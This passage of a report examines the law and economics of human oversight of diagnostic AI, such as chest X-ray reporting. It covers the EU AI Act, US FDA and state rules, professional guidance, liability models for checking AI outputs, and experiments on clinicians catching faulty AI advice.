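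A nominal human check may also fail to satisfy data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated result, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a deployer could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of that Act and still have made an automated decision. No court has extended this reasoning to X-ray reports, but a doctor who signs whatever the system produces would be an obvious test case.

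### Who is responsible for automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier write that, to their knowledge, Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their main criticism is that the Act gives the explicit duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the two parties that matter. The producer must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, while Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention it. Yet the bias occurs where the system is used, for example in a hospital, and psychological research traces it partly to conditions the producer cannot control, such as workload, tiredness and training. The producer does control the interface and the instructions, but a warning on the screen does little for a radiologist who has 200 reports to sign before her shift ends.

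Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading the "competence, training, and authority" in Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the hospital must also make its overseers aware of the bias as far as the hospital controls the causes. The wording allows this, and "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time per film. Article 14 also lets a producer specify measures for the hospital to carry out, such as a maximum number of films per session, though Laux and Ruschemeier do not pursue this route.

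Awareness is also a weak goal. A lighter workload reduces automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, and a doctor who knows about the bias may still be affected by it. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that producers will treat the clause as a duty to print a notice. They argue that it should be read to require measures that reduce the bias, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. This reading fits the article's purpose better than its wording, which requires only that overseers be enabled "to remain aware".

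The Act does not mention the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a producer worried about Article 14 has an incentive to design the system so that overseers reject too many outputs. The wrongful overrides would harm the hospital and its patients. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this harm to protect human autonomy.

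### When the duties apply, and what the Commission's draft adds

These duties do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices among these products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the 2028 date covers product laws in Section A of Annex I, which includes the medical device rules.

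A hospital may still have to meet both dates. The European Commission gives the example of software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without performing any clinical assessment or diagnosis. If such software is not a medical device, it falls under Annex III and the 2027 date, while the hospital's X-ray system has until August 2028.

Some systems will have longer to comply. Under its transitional rules, the Act covers a system already on the market before a cut-off date only once its design changes significantly. However, the European Commission notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The rules for medical devices may also change again. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the primary framework for medical AI.

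The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not binding and address only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for such systems and the duties of providers and deployers, so hospitals still lack official guidance on how much oversight is enough.

The draft has nonetheless entered the debate about overseers who have no real power. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that the draft says adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person "cannot in fact overturn the output". Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, is paraphrasing, and the draft's passage on human involvement is broader. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not affect whether a system's intended purpose falls within Annex III. A producer can claim an exemption if the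 system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, and the human role can help to show this, but merely requiring human involvement is not enough. A system can therefore stay high-risk even if the overseer has full power to overturn its output.

Medical devices cannot use the exemption, so a powerless overseer is instead a problem under the oversight duties. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to override the output, and Article 26 requires that she have the authority to do so. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to reverse an AI report would probably not meet that standard if the consultant is rarely available.

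The draft also describes what a real review involves, though for a different purpose. One exemption covers systems that compare completed human decisions with earlier patterns, as long as they do not replace or influence the human assessment without "proper human review". The European Commission takes "proper" to mean meaningful and comprehensive, and expects the reviewer to consider the system's result alongside the elements of the original assessment. If the Commission applied this standard to Article 14, a glance at the film would not be enough, and much of the time saved would be lost.

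### The independent-review condition in US device law

American federal law deals with review through the definition of a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians recommendations about particular patients, outside that definition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate such software as a device if it meets four conditions:

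- it does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. It expects the developer to describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how it was validated. Software for time-critical decisions does not qualify, because the clinician has little time to review its recommendations. The 2026 version is more lenient than the 2022 version when only one recommendation is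 clinically appropriate. In that case, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules merely because the software offers no alternatives.

A program that recommends an antibiotic from the patient's record and shows the guideline behind each recommendation could qualify. The chest X-ray system cannot, because it analyses an image. The condition concerns what the software shows. Like Article 14, it makes review possible but does not require anyone to carry it out, so a clinician who ignores the explanation does not breach it. The developer of an exempt program therefore avoids the FDA's device review on the basis of a human check that the FDA does not verify.

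### State laws that require a professional's review

Texas regulates clinicians directly through Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. The law allows a practitioner to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record, if she acts within the scope of her licence, no other law prohibits the use, and she "reviews all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. She must also tell her patients that she uses AI. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which start at $5,000 for a negligent violation.

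The word "all" rules out sampling, so the Texas law is stricter than the AI Act on how often someone must check. It is less clear on how thorough the check must be, because it requires review of the record. A radiologist can confirm in a few seconds that an AI-written report is complete and belongs to the right patient, but she has to read the film to find out whether the report is right about the lungs. The reference to medical records standards supports the narrower reading, which requires only the first check. Under that reading she could comply with the statute and still miss a tumour, though she would still have a duty under negligence law.

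Other states have regulated particular decisions. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision. This resembles selective review because the prohibition covers the outputs that would deprive a patient of treatment. A 2025 Illinois law prohibits therapists from using AI to generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

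### Rules of the medical profession

Professional bodies are more willing than legislators to hold individual doctors answerable for every AI-assisted decision. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. Its 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds the doctor responsible for how she responds to an AI recommendation. She should be able to give a reason for following it or departing from it. Following the system without a reason of her own may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

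A negligence court would not hear that last case, because the patient has no injury. A medical board can act without one, so in principle it could discipline the doctor for careless checking. Hospital records that require reasons only for overrides make agreement the easier choice. The policy also avoids this problem, but the doctor has to think through a justification every time, even for the great majority of outputs, which are correct.

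In October 2025, the World Medical Association adopted a statement on AI in medical care that calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", so that a licensed doctor keeps final authority over clinical decisions. The statement is ethical guidance and carries no sanction of its own. In Australia, the national regulator Ahpra tells practitioners to apply human judgment to any AI output and says that regulatory approval of a tool does not relieve them of this responsibility. Practitioners who use AI to write clinical notes must check that the notes are accurate. Ahpra works with national boards that can caution practitioners or restrict their registration.

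| Rule | Who must act | Must someone check each output? | What triggers intervention | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Producer | No, except for remote biometric identification | None stated; the overseer must be able to override in any situation | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital or other deployer | Not expressly; the instructions may require it | Reason to think that the system presents a risk | Same maximum as Article 14 |
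| US device exemption | Software developer | No; the clinician must be able to review the basis | None stated | The software counts as a device and the FDA can enforce device law |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioner | Every record created with AI | None stated beyond the review | Civil penalties |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurer | Every denial, delay or modification for medical necessity | A proposed refusal or change of care | Action by state insurance regulators |
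| Illinois therapy law | Licensed therapist | Every AI-generated treatment plan or recommendation | The professional does not approve it | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | Doctor | In effect, since each decision needs a reason | The doctor's own clinical judgment | None directly; state boards can discipline |
| World Medical Association | Doctor | A doctor keeps authority over each clinical decision | The doctor's own clinical judgment | None |
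| Ahpra | Practitioner | Yes, by applying judgment to any output | The practitioner's own judgment | Caution or restricted registration |

Most rules that require a check of each output apply to individual professionals. Hospitals and insurers control staffing, but only the California law requires an organisation to have a professional make each decision of a certain kind. A hospital can therefore buy a system to save reading time, give its radiologists a few seconds per film, and leave them answerable to their medical boards for reviews they had no time to do.

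### How regulators could test compliance

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test whether oversight meets Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. Or a tester can run an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set time while the tester records whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly.

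Checklists are cheap, but a hospital could satisfy every item and still have radiologists who approve everything. Empirical tests measure the right thing, but they require expertise, their results may not apply to other hospitals, and it is unclear how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test where the result is unclear. That would save money, but the hospital that most needs a test may be one that clearly passes the checklist. A better trigger for testing might be evidence in the logs, such as reports signed faster than anyone could read the film.

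Empirical testing is expensive because false all-clears are rare. To observe how a hospital's radiologists handle 30 of them, a tester would need about 3,900 cleared films at the East Kent rate given earlier, and about 32,700 at the Moscow rate. Even then, if the radiologists caught 15 of the 30, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two-thirds. In practice, a tester would have to plant faulty outputs among the real ones. Radiologists who know about the test may read more carefully than usual, and the test would need a safeguard to keep the planted reports out of patients' records.

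A regulator who wants to prove a breach after an accident has less evidence to use. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias, because a doctor may miss a faint shadow on a scan for many other reasons. They expect regulators and courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, the instructions and the time stamps of past decisions. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this purpose, since doctors may discover a missed tumour only after that.

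European standards bodies are developing technical standards that could make the tests more uniform. Langer and colleagues warn that without such standards, hospitals cannot know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement can be defended afterwards as the best one possible. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the required measures change as the evidence does. This would help regulators, but hospitals would have to keep up with the psychological literature or pay someone to do so.

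Records of overrides are hard to interpret, although hospitals can collect them automatically. Suppose two radiologists each review 1,000 films that the system has cleared at the Moscow error rate. One reads every film with perfect accuracy and the other approves everything unread. There is about a 40% chance that the 1,000 films contain no errors, in which case neither radiologist overrides anything and their records look the same. Bauer argues that the ability to oversee a system decays precisely when the system is good. If so, regulators will learn the least from the override records of the best systems.

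## Economic models of when checking is worth its cost

Few statutes or professional rules specify how closely someone must check an AI output, so courts will often have to decide how much checking was reasonable. American lawyers often approach such questions with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L) (B < P × L). English courts weigh similar factors without a formula, as in the cricket-ball case *Bolton v Stone*.

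Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the formula to hospitals that use diagnostic AI, where B includes the time and mental effort a clinician needs to verify an output. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases, that a wrong result costs the patient £20,000 on average, and that a check takes £30 of a doctor's time. P × L is £400, well above £30, so a hospital that skips the check looks negligent, assuming the check catches every error and never introduces a new one. A fairer calculation counts only the harm the check prevents and subtracts any harm it causes.

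### A condition for checking one output

Five quantities determine whether a check is worthwhile:

- e, the AI system's error rate;
- d, the share of its errors that the overseer corrects;
- s, the share of its correct outputs that she replaces with a wrong decision, or the wrongful override rate;
- L, the harm from a wrong final decision;
- c, the cost of the check.

The check pays when

e × d × L − (1 − e) × s × L > c

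The first term is the harm the overseer can expect to prevent, and the second is the harm she can expect to add. Suppose she corrects half of the system's errors but spoils 3% of its correct outputs. In the £20,000 example, she prevents £200 of harm per case and adds £588. The average patient is £388 worse off, and the hospital has also spent £30 on the check.

As a system improves, the overseer has fewer errors to correct but more correct outputs to spoil. Even if her time were free, checking every output would only break even at an error rate of s ÷ (d + s), which for this overseer is about 5.7%. Below that rate, it would do more harm than good.

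Htin argues that when a system detects patterns in an image that no human eye can see, the burden of verifying them approaches infinity, so the Hand formula no longer gives a usable answer. The condition above suggests instead that checking does little good because d is close to zero. A doctor can look at the image quickly and cheaply, but she will correct almost none of the errors, and giving her more time would not help.

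### Ten thousand cases

Now suppose, again for illustration, that the same system handles 10,000 cases and makes 200 errors. An overseer who checks every case corrects 100 of the errors but spoils 294 of the 9,800 correct outputs. That leaves 394 errors, almost twice as many as the system made alone.

Suppose instead that the hospital can identify the riskiest 1,000 cases, which contain 120 of the errors, and the overseer checks only those. She corrects 60 errors and spoils about 26 of the 880 correct outputs. The 60 errors she misses, the 26 she introduces and the 80 in the unchecked cases add up to about 166. That is fewer than the 200 errors the hospital would have without any checking, and it takes a tenth of the work of checking every case.

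The table varies the overseer's performance while the AI system still makes 200 errors.

| Errors corrected (d) | Correct outputs spoiled (s) | Errors left after checking all 10,000 | Errors left after checking the riskiest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 394 | 166 |
| 50% | 1% | 198 | 149 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 149 | 144 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 110 | 141 |
| 90% | 3% | 314 | 118 |
| 20% | 3% | 454 | 202 |

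If the overseer corrects half of the errors, checking everything reduces the total only if she spoils less than about 1% of correct outputs. If she spoils 3%, full checking increases the total even when she corrects every AI error, because her 294 wrongful overrides exceed the original 200 errors. Full checking leaves fewer errors than selective review when s is below about 0.45%, but the hospital then pays for 9,000 extra checks that correct only 40 more errors. Experiments in which clinicians receive faulty AI output measure d and s.

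If the hospital picked 1,000 cases at random, they would contain about 20 errors, and reviewing those cases would raise the total number of errors to about 219. This overseer helps only if the selected cases contain at least 57 of the 200 errors, nearly three times as many as a random sample. Trials are needed to find out whether working systems can select cases that well.

These totals treat an uncorrected AI error and a wrongful override as equally harmful. If the harms differ, each term of the condition needs its own L. When the first overseer checks all 10,000 cases, she corrects 100 AI errors and introduces 294 wrongful overrides, so she reduces total harm if an uncorrected AI error is at least three times as harmful as a wrongful override.

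The required ratio is higher for chest X-rays that a system has cleared, because so few of them are wrong. With the same d and s, rereading every cleared film in East Kent would reduce harm if a missed abnormality were at least about eight times as harmful as a false alarm. At the lower error rate in the Moscow study, the ratio would have to be about 65. A late cancer diagnosis may well be that much worse than an unnecessary CT scan, but many abnormalities on chest X-rays are much less serious than cancer. A hospital would also have to count the reading time and the longer waits it causes for patients.

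### Who pays, and who takes care

Whether a hospital makes a worthwhile check depends partly on who pays for the harm. Buiten and colleagues start with a single firm that decides how much to spend on reducing the probability of a failure. In their version of fault-based liability, the court estimates what that probability would have been with the right amount of care and charges the firm only for the excess. In their example, the harm is €1 million and the probability of failure is 5% when it should have been 1%. Four-fifths of the risk is due to the firm's fault, so it pays €800,000, whereas under strict liability it would pay the full €1 million.

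The fault-based rule and strict liability encourage the same amount of care, because under either one, cutting the probability of harm by one percentage point saves the firm €10,000 in expected damages. But a careful firm with a 1% probability of harm owes nothing under the fault-based rule and an average of €10,000 under strict liability, which may be enough to keep a useful product off the market. Buiten and colleagues still prefer strict liability where failures are rare and affect many people at once, because courts don't have to work out the right level of care under it. Where accidents are frequent and unrelated, a court could compare the number of accidents with a benchmark. A hospital could estimate that number by checking a sample of the X-rays that its system has cleared.

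When two parties can reduce a risk, economists usually want to make the least-cost avoider liable, meaning the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Htin thinks this is usually the producer, because building an understandable system once costs less than having every user compensate for an opaque one, though he gives no figures. His argument is convincing for features such as a warning that an X-ray film is unlike the training data, but not for precautions the producer can't take, such as asking the patient about a cough.

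Buiten and colleagues show that the answer also depends on how the two parties' efforts combine. If the efforts are substitutes, care by either party is enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that care costs €25,000 and reduces the probability of a €1 million loss from 5% to 1%, saving €40,000 on average. If the court splits the damages equally, each party saves only €20,000 by taking care, so neither does. Liability should therefore fall on one party, ideally the least-cost avoider. If the court picks the wrong one, that party can pay the other to take over the task, if the two can bargain easily.

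If the efforts are complements, both parties must take care or the risk stays high. A self-driving car, for example, needs both reliable sensors and working software. In Buiten and colleagues' numerical example, a lapse by either party raises the probability of a €1 million loss from 3% to 5%, adding €20,000 of expected harm. They propose that each party pay €400,000 if an accident follows a lapse and the court cannot tell who lapsed. A party that lapses then faces a 5% chance of paying €400,000, an expected payment of €20,000, which equals the expected harm it adds. The victim receives €800,000 in total, less than the full loss. The court needs to know both probabilities to use this rule, and Buiten and colleagues concede that it usually will not.

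The hospital may also stop taking care if it doubts that the producer has been careful, because its own care then seems wasted. Buiten and colleagues suggest that the court could hold a party fully liable if that party cannot prove it took care. This would give hospitals another reason to document their checks.

Checking an AI system's X-ray report involves both substitutes and complements. A more accurate system and a more careful reader are substitutes, since either can prevent a missed tumour. But the reader also needs the system's producer to explain which X-rays it handles badly, and that information is useless unless someone acts on it, so the producer's explanation and the reader's care are complements.

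### When operator liability leads to checking

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model the decision to check an output more directly. Their model has a producer of an AI system and an expert, such as a doctor, who decides whether to buy it. The producer sets the price and decides how much to invest in accuracy, an amount the expert cannot observe. The expert chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one, such as surgery, which brings a gain but does greater harm if the patient is unsuitable.

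The system recommends one of the two treatments. When it works reliably, the recommendation is correct. When it hallucinates, producing a plausible but baseless answer, the recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay for a check that exposes a hallucination with a fixed probability before choosing the treatment. If she follows a recommendation to operate and the patient suffers harm, either she or the producer pays compensation, depending on the liability rule. Her reputation suffers under either rule.

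An expert who is liable makes the decisions that are best for everyone, given the system's accuracy. She does not use a poor system, checks the recommendations of a middling one and follows a very good one without checking. For one of their graphs, De Chiara and colleagues assume that the risky treatment is wrong for 30% of patients and that a check exposes 80% of hallucinations. With the numbers behind that graph, their formulas imply that a liable expert checks recommendations to operate if the system is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. These numbers illustrate the model and do not describe any real hospital.

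If the operator is liable, the producer stops investing in accuracy. The operator cannot see how accurate the system is, so she will not pay more for a better one, and the producer pays no damages when it fails. If the producer is liable, it invests in accuracy to avoid damages, but the operator then has less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, because otherwise it reduces accuracy without any added monitoring in return.

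Even when a liable expert would check, it may be better to make the producer liable. In the example used for the graph, making the expert liable is better only while the system is correct less than about 83% of the time. Between 83% and 95%, the expert's checks are still worth their cost, but the extra investment a liable producer would make is worth more. The best rule can therefore change as the technology improves.

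When the producer is liable, a doctor who worries about her reputation may refuse to use an AI system because she knows she will not bother to check its output. A doctor who becomes better at spotting hallucinations may also end up with a less accurate system, because the producer relies on her to catch errors.

De Chiara and colleagues also examine a rule that resembles a duty to monitor. The expert is liable if she didn't check the output, and the producer is liable if she did. This rule leads to too much checking. If the risky treatment suits most patients, the expert may already intend to follow the recommendation and check only to shift liability. A check that finds nothing protects her, so the worse she is at finding hallucinations, the more she gains from a pointless check. A court that accepted a radiologist's signature as proof of a check would create the same incentive.

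The model probably overstates the value of checking. Its expert never mistakes a reliable recommendation for a hallucination, so she wrongly overrides the system only when she discards a hallucination that happened to be right. In the example of 10,000 cases, overrides of sound outputs caused most of the harm. If the model included them, a liable expert would have reason to stop checking at a lower level of accuracy, and the case for operator liability would be weaker.

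### Operators who trust the system too much

The expert in that model forms realistic expectations about the system, whereas *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) studies an operator who overestimates its accuracy. A policymaker first chooses the liability rule, and the producer then chooses the system's quality and price. The operator decides whether to buy a prediction and, if the prediction favours a risky decision, whether to put further effort into her own judgment before she acts.

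The system predicts from a scan whether the patient has cancer, for example, and the operator puts this effort into working out whether that patient would benefit from intensive treatment. She does not reread the scan, but her judgment still prevents some of the harm from wrong predictions, because she sometimes finds that the treatment would not be worthwhile even if the prediction were right.

Strict liability for the operator works well if she judges the system's accuracy correctly. She subtracts the damages she expects to owe from the price she will pay for the system, so the producer earns more by building a better one. An overconfident operator subtracts too little, so the producer can overcharge her for a lower-quality system. She also sees less need to use her own judgment.

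A numerical example of their formula shows the second effect. Suppose a wrong decision causes £100,000 of harm, the treatment is worth £40,000 to half of the patients and nothing to the rest, and the system is right 98% of the time. A fully liable operator gains £800 on average by using her judgment. If she wrongly believes the system is right 99% of the time, she expects to gain only £400. If using her judgment costs her £500 in effort, she should do it, but her overconfidence in the system stops her.

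Making the producer fully liable removes its incentive to exploit the operator's mistake, but the operator then has no damages to fear and never makes the effort. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore recommend sharing the damages when the operator's judgment is valuable and not too costly, with the operator paying just enough to make the effort worthwhile for her. Otherwise, they recommend that the producer pay everything. In the illustration above, an operator with correct beliefs would need to bear at least 70% of the damages for a £500 effort to be worthwhile.

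Obidzinski and Oytana find that a negligence rule for the producer generally works better still. A court sets a minimum quality for the system, and a producer that falls short of it pays all the damages. If the producer meets the standard, the operator bears the damages, so she has a strong reason to use her judgment. How well the rule works depends heavily on where the court sets the standard. If it is too low, the producer builds a poor system and the overconfident operator does not notice. If it is too high, the producer may prefer to ignore it and pay the damages, and the operator then stops making an effort. They add that the producer may misjudge what standard courts will apply, and that courts may struggle to tell whether a wrong prediction came from careless development or from poor training data.

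The two models differ on why a producer may build a poor system when the operator is liable. In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, the operator cannot see the system's quality, so publishing reliable accuracy figures would solve the problem. In the other, the operator is overconfident and could still expect too few errors after seeing the same figures. Publishing accuracy figures is therefore a good idea under either model, but if overconfidence is common, it is not enough to justify leaving all the liability with the hospital.

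### Making the producer pay when nobody was careless

Guerra, Parisi and Pi, in *Liability for Robots* (2021), propose a different combination, which they call manufacturer residual liability. A careless operator or victim bears the loss. If neither was careless, the producer pays, even if the robot had no defect. In their model, the operator and the potential victim choose how careful to be, and the producer chooses how much to invest in safer robots. "Robot" here means any machine that makes decisions in place of a person.

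The operator and the victim have a reason to be careful, because care frees them from liability. The producer has to pay for the remaining accidents, so it has a reason to make the machine safer. It also includes these expected payments in its price. This makes safer machines cheaper relative to dangerous ones, and operators have to take the remaining risk into account when they decide how much to use a machine.

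The proposal mainly concerns accidents that are nobody's fault in the usual sense. One example is a self-driving car that has no data showing that a stretch of road is unusually slippery. No court would call the missing information a defect, but a producer that has to pay for such accidents may find it worthwhile to let its cars share road data.

The same could apply to a missed tumour. Suppose a hospital sends the films of high-risk patients to a radiologist, and the AI system misses a tumour on the film of a patient the hospital had no reason to consider high-risk. If the court accepts that the hospital was careful, the producer compensates the patient. Under negligence law, nobody would have to pay if nobody was at fault.

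The incentives depend on how courts define a careless operator. If courts decide that a competent radiologist would have caught every error, the operator is always careless and the producer never pays. If courts require a check of every output, hospitals will make checks that are not worth their cost, as under the conditional rule in De Chiara and colleagues. The incentives work best if courts treat skipping a check as careless only when the check would have met the condition at the start of this section. Guerra and colleagues note that overriding a robot's decisions is difficult for operators and often unwise.

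### Contractual penalties for missing oversight

Bauer considers oversight that a company sells as a service. For example, a firm might use AI to write X-ray reports for hospitals and promise that qualified radiologists oversee them. The hospital cannot tell whether those radiologists would catch a faulty report. The firm can make its claim credible by agreeing to pay a large sum if a report turns out to be wrong, because a firm without capable radiologists could not afford such a promise. The penalty in the model is this contractual payment, not a fine on the overseer.

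The payment has to be larger than the hospital's loss, because the hospital cannot prove every failure. If it can prove 85% of them, the firm must promise to pay about 1.18 times the loss for the hospital to break even on average. The multiple rises if the firm checks its reports with a second AI system built on the same model, since the two systems will share some errors that go unnoticed. If the shared errors reduce provable failures by 30%, the firm must promise about 1.7 times the loss.

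The firm also needs enough money to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), English courts have enforced a contractual penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest it protects. Bauer asks what would happen if courts accepted maintaining human oversight as such an interest. In his deliberately circular model, clients pay for real oversight only if courts will enforce large promises, and courts enforce them only if there is a market for real oversight to protect.

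Two stable outcomes are therefore possible. In his figures for England, if firms and clients expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, expectations rise to four times the loss. If they expect less, expectations fall to compensation for the loss alone, and no promise can distinguish a firm with capable radiologists from one without. A long withdrawal of insurance can move the market from the first outcome to the second, because firms can no longer back their promises, and the market does not recover when the insurance returns. In one simulation, the decline becomes permanent after three periods without adequate cover, while a withdrawal of one period does no lasting damage.

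There are good reasons not to rely on these figures. They come from a single-author preprint from September 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. Bauer chose the parameters from legal sources and his own earlier work instead of estimating them from contracts, and he knows of no court that has recognised the interest his argument depends on. He verified part of the mathematics by computer, which shows that those conclusions follow from his assumptions but not that courts behave as he assumes. He also calculates that the harm from the bad outcome cannot exceed the cost of redrafting the contracts so that the payment is no longer a penalty.

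The argument's simpler first step is more useful to a hospital. The harder it is to prove that oversight failed, the more a provider has to promise for the promise to be credible. A hospital buying oversight should also ask whether the checker and the AI system are likely to make the same mistakes.

### When the assumptions fail

The results of these models depend on what courts can observe. A rule that excuses a careful operator works only if the court can tell that she was careful. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that nobody can observe mental effort, so their negligence standard applies to the producer's quality, not the operator's judgment. Under the conditional rule of De Chiara and colleagues, a court may need to know both that the expert checked and what she found. If the court cannot learn what she found, an expert with little reputation at stake may check, discover a hallucination,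 follow it anyway and leave the producer to pay.

Selective review is easier for a court to check. The court can see from a hospital's records which films its rule selected and whether a radiologist opened them, and it can examine the rule itself with the help of experts. The court still cannot see how carefully the radiologist looked, but it has far fewer readings to investigate.

Someone also has to estimate the probabilities. Htin would require hospitals to report serious failures and near-misses to a central database, and he expects insurers to use the data to set premiums. A hospital would then adopt a precaution if it cost less than it saved in premiums. Reports of failures would help estimate e, but they would reveal little about d and s, because an error the overseer missed may never be discovered and a wrongful override may look like caution.

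The models mostly treat the operator as one person who both bears the liability and does the checking. In an English hospital, however, the trust usually pays the damages while a radiologist reads the films. A trust that becomes liable can give the radiologist more time, or it can tell her to be careful without reducing her workload. The models predict that liability will produce the right amount of checking, but the checking is likely to improve only if she gets more time.

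They also assume that attention does not fade. Htin describes a case where it did, the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. If an overseer who reads all 10,000 cases grows tired and corrects only 20% of the errors, 454 remain. If she reads only 1,000 cases and can keep correcting half of the errors in them, selective review still leaves 166.

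Fading attention also changes the liability results. In the example behind the graph, if a check exposed only 40% of hallucinations instead of 80%, a liable expert would check systems that are right between about 64% and 90% of the time, a narrower range than before. Fading attention would matter most for accurate systems, because an overseer who rarely sees an error is the most likely to stop looking for one.

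Models of checking also commonly assume that errors are independent. Suppose that an AI system misses 2% of tumours and a radiologist checking the same films misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.2% of tumours. But a tumour too faint for the system to detect may also be too faint for the radiologist. If she misses half of the system's misses for this reason and 10% of the rest, 1.1% of tumours get past both, more than five times as many. A hospital that estimates d from her general accuracy will therefore overestimate how many of the system's misses she will catch. It needs to measure her accuracy on the films that the system gets wrong.

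Errors can also cluster in time. A system that is usually wrong in 2% of cases may be wrong in 10% after a hospital installs a new X-ray machine. The overseer in the first example has a break-even rate of 5.7%, so she should check every case only when the error rate rises to 10%. Out of 10,000 cases, she would then correct 500 of the 1,000 errors and introduce 270 new ones, leaving 770. With aggregate monitoring, a hospital can tell when to switch from selective review to a full check and back.

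## Experiments on whether clinicians catch faulty AI output

To predict what a human check will achieve, a hospital needs to know what share of an AI system's errors its doctors correct and what share of its correct outputs they replace with a wrong decision. Researchers measure both rates by giving clinicians cases whose answers are known, for example from a biopsy. An AI system, or what the clinicians believe to be one, suggests a diagnosis for each case. Some suggestions are wrong because the system made a mistake or the researchers inserted one. Usually, other clinicians judge the same cases without advice, or each clinician answers once before seeing the suggestion and again afterward.

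Some experiments only compare wrong advice with correct advice and don't measure how clinicians do without any, which makes the harm from wrong advice look larger. Suppose doctors are right in 70% of cases on their own, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice is 35 points lower than with correct advice, but only 20 points lower than with no AI.

### Three experiments from 2023

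Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A simulated system, which the radiologists thought was a new AI product, suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience level. When the suggestion was correct, each group rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

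Experience helped, but even the best group corrected fewer than half of the errors. The experiment had no group without advice, so it is unclear how many of those mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. They also rated about one in five mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was correct, so some of the images were probably hard.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues also tested clinicians without AI, a comparison missing from the mammogram experiment. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a systematically biased model, which might, for example,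 diagnose pneumonia because a patient was over 80, lowered it by 11.3 points. This drop is far smaller than in the mammogram experiment, partly because it is measured against unaided performance.

The third experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by Agarwal and colleagues, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which did improve their accuracy. They gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray they had just looked at.

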